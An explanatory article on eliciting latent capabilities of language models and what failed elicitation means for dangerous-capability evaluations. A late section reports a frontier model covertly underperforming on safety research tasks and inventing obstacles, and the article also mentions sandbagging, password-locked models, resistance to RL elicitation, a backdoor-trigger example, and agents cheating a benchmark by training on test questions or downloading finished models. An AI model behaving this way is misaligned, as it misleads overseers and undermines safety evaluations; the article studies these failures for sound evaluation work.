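The model almost always fails on a single attempt, yet it will probably solve the task at least once in 100. To estimate pass@k for one task, researchers usually make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and calculate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those attempts includes a success.

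The calculation has to be done task by task. A model with an average success rate of 2% might have a 2% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve 2% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its pass@100 would be 87% in the first case and 2% in the second.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

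In a hypothetical example, the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99.4% |
| RL-trained model | 45% | 50% |

Lucky guesses explain only a little of the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 of the hardest solvable GSM8K problems and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also gave the base models no worked examples, which probably lowered their scores. They conclude that RL made these models better at finding solutions they could already reach but taught them no fundamentally new reasoning. The elicitation was still incomplete, because the RL-trained models' accuracy on a single attempt stayed more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts.

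With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each got. Terminus-4B and Cai and colleagues' search model also learned from stronger models, so the finding that RL mostly elicits existing abilities doesn't necessarily apply to them.

### The dispute over agents

An agent can use what it finds in one step to choose the next, so RL might achieve more with agents than with single answers. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using Qwen2.5-7B with a search tool. They trained one copy with RL and another with SFT, both on 200 problems. They gave each version 64 attempts at each of 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first.

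| Version | Questions solved at least once | Gained over the base model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77 | – | – |
| After RL | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| After SFT | 73 | 3 | 7 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on such questions. RL made no net difference on mathematics problems without a tool, which the training did not include.

The evidence for an enlargement is weak. If RL made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as five against one would still occur about one time in five. A question that the base model fails 64 times may still be within its ability, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all 64 more than half the time.

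RL's lead over SFT is better supported, with nine questions that only the RL version solved and one that only the SFT version solved. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lead to the model's own exploration, since both versions trained on the same problems. But they built the SFT demonstrations from the dataset's annotations, and demonstrations taken from a strong model's runs might have taught the model more.

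The dispute was still open in April 2026, when the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) described the base model's limits as "largely unbreached" by RL. In November, Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported evidence for the other side in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). On four interactive benchmarks, their RL-trained agents kept their lead over the base models as the number of attempts grew.

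Zhu and colleagues also tested single steps to see whether training makes each one more reliable. They started Qwen3-4B, before and after RL, from the same half-finished runs, sampled 16 possible next actions from each version and scored them. One task was programming, scored with unit tests. The other was FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a program can calculate the value of every move.

| | Programming | FrozenLake |
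|---|---|---|
| RL version chose better actions, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| RL version chose better actions, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base version finished successfully after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| RL version finished successfully after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

RL did not improve the model's next step in ordinary situations and may have made it slightly worse. The gain came from recovering after mistakes and from later stages of the run. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the RL agents had less chance to repair their errors, and their lead shrank. On some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

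Their analysis of probabilities helps explain why resampling whole runs can underestimate an agent's ability. On terminal tasks, the base model assigned nearly as much probability to the RL agent's individual actions as to its own. Yet the RL agent's complete successful runs were vastly more probable under the RL-trained weights than under the base weights. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions, and the base model chooses each one half the time. A whole run then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and 128 attempts give only a 12% chance of at least one success. Pass@k would make the ability look absent even though the base model often chooses each correct action.

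However, the probabilities of complete runs exaggerate the change, because they are probabilities of producing the exact words of the reasoning and actions. A base model that never produces those words may still solve the task with different ones. The higher pass@k is better evidence that RL added something, possibly the ability to combine familiar steps, which is the middle row in Qu's classification of what training has to do.

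### Right actions before any reasoning

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the improvement within a single turn. Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They trained agents, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on household tasks, simulated science experiments and tool calls. For SFT, they used successful runs by GPT-5.4, a commercial model, so these agents are distilled.

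At several points during training, they had the agent choose an action both after its usual reasoning and without reasoning first. To prevent the reasoning, they began its response with the marker that opens an action, so it had to act at once.

Both kinds of action improved at about the same rate. Reasoning helped throughout, but its advantage didn't grow. Liu and colleagues also replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action. Agents from later in training were more likely to ignore the replacement and choose the action they would have taken without any reasoning.

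So training on written reasoning had largely taught the agents to go straight from the situation to the action. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent's prompt contains the whole history of the run and is much longer than its reasoning. About 80% of the model's attention went to the prompt when it chose an action. On mathematics and exam questions, which have short prompts, the answers with and without reasoning did not agree more often as training went on.

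Such direct associations may be narrow, as they were in Kovalenko and Redchych's office assistant. When Liu and colleagues trained on the reasoning but not the action in 30% of the examples, RL-trained Qwen3-4B succeeded on 52% of unfamiliar household tasks instead of 44%. Its success rate on familiar tasks barely changed, from 82% to 83%.

The experiment shows where in a response the improvement appears, but not whether the ability was latent. Training could have added new knowledge about which action to take, or it could have let the model immediately make a choice that it could already work out slowly. A researcher could test this by having the untrained model reason at length, several times, about the same situations. If it usually reached the actions that the trained model chooses immediately, then training mostly removed the need for that reasoning.

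### Reachable by sampling, by prompting or by a small change

These methods test different claims, and one can be true of a model when the others are false. An ability is reachable by sampling if the model sometimes succeeds with the given prompt before fine-tuning. It is reachable by prompting if some reasonable prompt makes the model succeed reliably. It is reachable by a small weight change if a little training is enough for the model to succeed.

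Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models show how much the first two can differ. Where the lock made a model produce random tokens, thousands of attempts without the password would yield practically no correct answers, while adding the one-sentence password restores the ability. The opposite case is a model that succeeds 2% of the time under every prompt anyone tries. It needs 50 attempts per success on average, so it can be useful if a program checks the answers, but not if someone needs a good report on the first attempt.

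Sampling results also depend on the model's settings. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), turning on a model's reasoning mode let it recall facts that it had rarely or never produced in repeated attempts with the mode off.

A small weight change can succeed where ordinary prompts fail, as it did with the hidden coding ability in *The Elicitation Game*. But this is the weakest of the three as evidence that the ability already existed, because even a small change can add something new. Sampling is more direct evidence because the model succeeds before any fine-tuning, provided the success isn't a guess.

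Sampling could also test whether a model could already work efficiently before fine-tuning, although the studies of pass@k count only correct results. Suppose a fine-tuned agent solves a task in 6 tool calls and the untrained one usually needs 14. A researcher could run the untrained agent 100 times on that task and count the successful runs with 6 calls or fewer. If there were three, and their logs showed sound work instead of lucky guesses, the agent could already solve the task that efficiently, and training made it do so regularly. Choi and colleagues' results suggest the same for some of the unnecessary calls, since their models learned to make fewer calls from shortened versions of their own runs.

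## What failed elicitation means for capability evaluations

When a language model fails a test of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network, the evaluator may wrongly report that it lacks the capability. The test shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and training that the evaluator tried, and someone else may have better ones.

Underrating a dangerous capability can lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs, whereas underrating a terminal helper only wastes some tokens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating the worst case.

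### From a failed test to a bound on risk

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a substitute task that resembles the dangerous one, tries to elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the original risk. If the risk is hacking, the measure might be the number of company networks a model could break into in a month, and the substitute task might be a set of simulated networks. If the evaluator fails to elicit the model's best performance, the final estimate can be too low even when the simulation is realistic.

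Elicitation can have two aims. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get a model to do by prompting it, giving it tools or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do by itself in deployment, where a real situation could trigger dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing.

For human-bounding elicitation, the evaluator has to compare the labour and skills of the red team, testers who play the attackers, with those of the real attackers. The red team must be at least as capable. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it represents.

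Generalization-bounding elicitation needs a different argument, because the evaluator has to show that nothing in the model's behaviour held its score down. Redwood suggests starting from a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. The evaluator then lists what could make even this version underperform: it may hold back deliberately, still avoid harmful tasks, or imitate a human's approach when another would work better. Helpful-only training probably removes a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance also shows up during the training. It is less likely to remove deliberate underperformance on a few important tasks, so the evaluator must either argue that such underperformance is unlikely or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

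Fine-tuning on the task can also fail to reveal the ability. If an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model might underperform only on one of the other five. Human demonstrations may teach a strategy that doesn't suit the model. Redwood points out that agents on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do, so copying the experts might make the agents perform worse.

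### How much better elicitation can add

In March 2024, METR published an early estimate of how much capability an evaluation can miss. It ran agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions with web search. With a simple scaffold, the pretrained GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded about 30%. METR estimated the gain at 26 percentage points, roughly the same as the gain from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

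METR then tried to improve the agent by rewriting the prompts, adding tools, and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose by another 8 percentage points, to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically better once a developer has competently fine-tuned its model for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

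The two gains are hard to compare. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better examples might have closed part of the 26-point gap. It also made its own improvements without fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations or having full access to the weights.

Later results weaken the view that better elicitation would add little to a well-trained model's measured performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five commercial models with three scaffolds on GAIA's two easier levels. The first scaffold was a single loop of reasoning and action, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting. On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst.

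That figure depends on how Starace handled runs stopped by a software fault. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The single-loop scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. And the best of three scaffolds will beat the worst by some margin through chance alone, so small gaps such as the 6 points for GPT-5.5 are weak evidence of a real difference.

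The results didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. At the harder level, Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, gained the most from structured scaffolds, and agents using those scaffolds made fewer tool calls and recovered from errors more often. None of the five models is known to be small, so the size of the effect may differ for a 4-billion-parameter agent.

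Starace also cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

The size of the possible gain matters most when a score is close to a safety threshold. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if a model solved half of a set of tasks, and the model solves 30% in a first test. If better elicitation adds 8 points, the model stays below the threshold, but if it adds 28, the model reaches 58% and the developer would have wrongly left out safeguards because of the first test.

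### When anyone can retrain the model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use, repeat tests as methods improve, and withdraw the model if necessary. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses this control. Anyone with enough computing power can then fine-tune the model, and people can keep applying new methods to it for years. A prompt-only test therefore omits one of an attacker's main options. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that risk tests for open-weight models should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify them, including fine-tuning.

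OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss-120b, which is much larger than the small models discussed here. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model, mainly with RL, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

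Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 overall on OpenAI's internal tests, but did about as well on average on four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

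Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Part of the biology gain came from removing refusals. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version scored above the estimated human expert level. In cybersecurity, where the model had not been refusing, any gain was within the margin of error. The model often wasted time on slow commands, used tools badly or gave up too soon. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training barely helped, because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent.

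That fits METR's 2024 result, but the cybersecurity tests used simple scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better scaffolds, such as a main agent with subagents, might have raised the scores. They also gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with the other open models. The study is therefore better evidence of how gpt-oss compared with o3 than of the most gpt-oss could do.

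METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, including extra training data for a weak area of biology. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability. OpenAI said it had set internal criteria in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders who see the model's scores therefore can't tell how close it came to the threshold.

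OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published account, though METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions.

#### Agents that do the fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how to train models. An attacker might instead have an AI agent do the training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave commercial agents four pretrained models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. For each model and benchmark, the agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to improve the score. It had to find its own data and write its own training code.

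The table gives averages over the four small models. The last column is for the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

| Benchmark | Pretrained, standard prompt | Pretrained, prompt with examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tool calls | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
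| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven benchmarks | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Opus had the highest average of any agent, but most of its lead over the prompt with examples came from one benchmark. On tool calls, adding examples to the prompt made almost no difference, while training brought the models close to the developers' versions. Someone who tried only the prompts with and without examples would have concluded that the models couldn't write tool calls. On programming, the examples worked better than the agent's training, so an evaluator who used only that training would also have underrated the models.

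Agents sometimes train a model to do better on one narrow task than its developers' own version does. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calls, compared with 67% for Google's version, which also has to handle many other tasks. The training was cheap. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised Gemma-3-4B from 0% to 37.3% on programming in just over nine hours, using $4.62 of model calls and at most about $30 of processor time.

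These agents could not yet replace a skilled training team, but the best scores were rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% on average, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. An estimate of what unskilled attackers can do will therefore go out of date as agents improve, even if the small model never changes.

An evaluator could use such agents to elicit abilities cheaply, but would have to check their work. Some agents in the experiment trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Both produce high scores that don't measure the original model's abilities.

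### What official rules and guidelines require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (July 2025) requires companies that sign it to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Its examples include prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools, more computation per answer and fine-tuning. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have.

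Under the Code, evaluation teams should also get enough computing power, staff and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. They should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations.

Most small models probably fall outside these rules. The Code applies to models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A 4-billion-parameter model could still be dangerous after fine-tuning for one narrow job, but the Code may not require its developer to test for that.

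Outside evaluators often have less access to a model than the company's own staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that companies often give them limited access, limited information and little time. It criticises the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. It proposes three levels of access, from use of the model with minimal information about it to full access to its internals with comprehensive information. Evaluators at the lowest level can try prompts and scaffolds but usually cannot fine-tune the weights, so their failure to elicit a capability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

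Companies also differ in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight of them had reported by November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, such as tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. OpenAI also listed custom post-training but didn't specify which tests had used it. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may do more than they report, but outsiders can't take unreported work into account.

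METR (2024) offers practical guidelines for deciding when to stop. The evaluator first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best available scaffold. The evaluator then runs the model on practice tasks, looks for the causes of failure, and tries to fix them. The final score comes from separate test tasks. METR sorts the failures into three kinds, each resembling a case from the earlier experiments.

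| Kind of failure | What the evaluator does | METR's example | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to the ability | Fix it, or count the run as a success | The model breaks a simple formatting rule | The 2-billion-parameter image-search model left out the tag around its answer |
| Trade-off: easy to fix on this task, but the fix may harm others | Fix it in the test, or work on it in practice and let remaining failures count | A summary is too terse and omits important information | The untrained terminal helper wrote reports that the main agent couldn't use |
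| Real: no obvious fix | Work on it in practice and let remaining failures count | The model struggles to use earlier information | GPT-5-Nano copied numbers incorrectly from a long problem |

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover improvements they did not try. METR recommends that another team later try to beat the score to test these claims. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability the evaluators can verify.

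METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses. When it wrote them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether its three kinds of failure behave as expected. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that the approach can overestimate a model if evaluators dismiss real failures as spurious. The guidelines limit this risk by requiring that non-specialists could recognise and correct spurious behaviour, and that the same mistake occurs repeatedly.

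### How far elicitation should go

Thorough elicitation is too expensive for evaluators to try everything on every model. Each dangerous capability may need its own tasks, training data and scaffold, and METR's guidelines require someone to read every test run that fell short of the best score. A sensible order is to fix the obvious faults first, then try a small fine-tuning run, and reserve long RL runs for models that come near a threshold. PostTrainBench suggests that the small fine-tuning run may cost only tens of dollars for small models.

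Fine-tuning may also teach the model the dangerous task and make it look more capable than it was. Redwood gives the example of training a model to behave badly whenever its prompt contains "2024". Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success after such training would be almost no evidence of what the model would have done without it. Evaluators can make the training tasks less similar to the test tasks, but they may then miss a model that underperforms only on the test tasks.

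Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill instead of revealing one it already had, and whether this is a problem depends on the evaluator's aim. If the aim is to learn what a model might do by itself with its current weights, counting a skill that the evaluator's training taught it overstates the danger. If the aim is to learn what attackers could do with published weights, the distinction hardly matters, because attackers can use the same training. The risk then depends on whether they could get the data, expertise and computing power.

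A test can also assume that attackers have more resources than they do. A million-dollar RL run is poor evidence of what a lone amateur with a rented GPU could do. The EU Code's security rules describe a serious non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million trying to break into a company. The attacker assumed in the OpenAI study had a similar or larger budget, so the results are more relevant to well-funded groups than to amateurs.

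However, the person who fine-tunes a model may not be the person who misuses it. Someone can publish a retrained version for others to download, and Wallace and colleagues note that people had already published versions of several open models retrained to remove refusals. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model for legitimate research and then publishes the weights. OpenAI's instructions excluded that case from METR's review. Evaluators of open-weight models therefore have to consider the skills of the most capable person who might share an improved version, as well as those of the typical attacker.

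A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level cybersecurity challenges at least once. An attacker breaking into a live system would probably attract attention long before that, but someone searching public code for flaws can make hundreds of attempts in private and keep the ones that work.

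The cost of each attempt matters for the same reason. If fine-tuning halves that cost, an attacker gets twice as many successes for the same money, even if the success rate stays the same.

### When a model can do the task but does less

A model can also score low because of how it reacts to a task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when the company's researchers asked it to help with safety research.

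To test this, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on improving capabilities. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a news report on the study, Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

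The gap narrowed when the researchers left out runs in which the model had shown reservations.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to hide reduced help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The pattern links the lower scores to ethical doubts, although the model may have more doubts about tasks it would have done worse on anyway. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately hiding its abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a simpler explanation from Marcus Williams, that the model finds the tasks questionable but doesn't want to refuse them openly.

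An instruction to be careful, which many testers would expect to help, widened the gap by 50%. Changing the subject while keeping the technical work the same was more informative, because a model that lacked the skill should have failed equally in both versions. If a small model fails at a sensitive task, an evaluator could use the same method by giving it a harmless task that needs the same steps.

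A more deliberate failure is also possible in principle. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that models can learn to resist RL-based elicitation.

### What a report on a failed test should include

Most published evaluations give readers too little information to judge a failure. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that test language models. Only 18.4% of those with full text available gave the test date. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A reader could easily think "AI cannot diagnose this disease" applies to current models, even if the experiment used an older, cheaper model with a plain prompt and no tools.

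Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine aspects of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the scaffold. If each preserves 90% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, the test measures $0.9^9$, or about 39%, of what the model can do. In practice the effects interact, and a good scaffold can make up for a poor prompt, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly modest losses could accumulate.

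One proposed checklist has 13 items for reporting the model version and test configuration. AISI's protocol has researchers establish a baseline and report both the methods that worked and those that didn't. The failed methods are especially important to report when researchers conclude that a model can't do something, because they are the evidence for that conclusion.

A report of failed elicitation should therefore list the prompts, scaffolds, tools and training methods the evaluators tried, and how many variants of each. It should state how much time, money and data they used, and any limits on steps or tokens. It should also give the success rate and the cost per success, and name any missing arms of a full ablation, such as an optimized prompt or a fine-tuned version of the same model.

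For example, suppose an evaluator tests a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 simulated networks. "The model cannot break into networks" would be a poor summary of the results. An invented but more useful report might read as follows:

> We tried 30 prompts in two scaffolds over ten working days, with a limit of 50 tool calls per run. The best combination succeeded on 6% of the networks, at $8 per success. After LoRA fine-tuning on 400 demonstrations, the model succeeded on 22%, at $2 per success. We did not try RL or put solved examples in the prompt.

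A developer deciding whether to publish the weights can see from this report that a modest amount of training nearly quadrupled the success rate and cut the cost of each success by three quarters. The report also shows which experiments to fund next.
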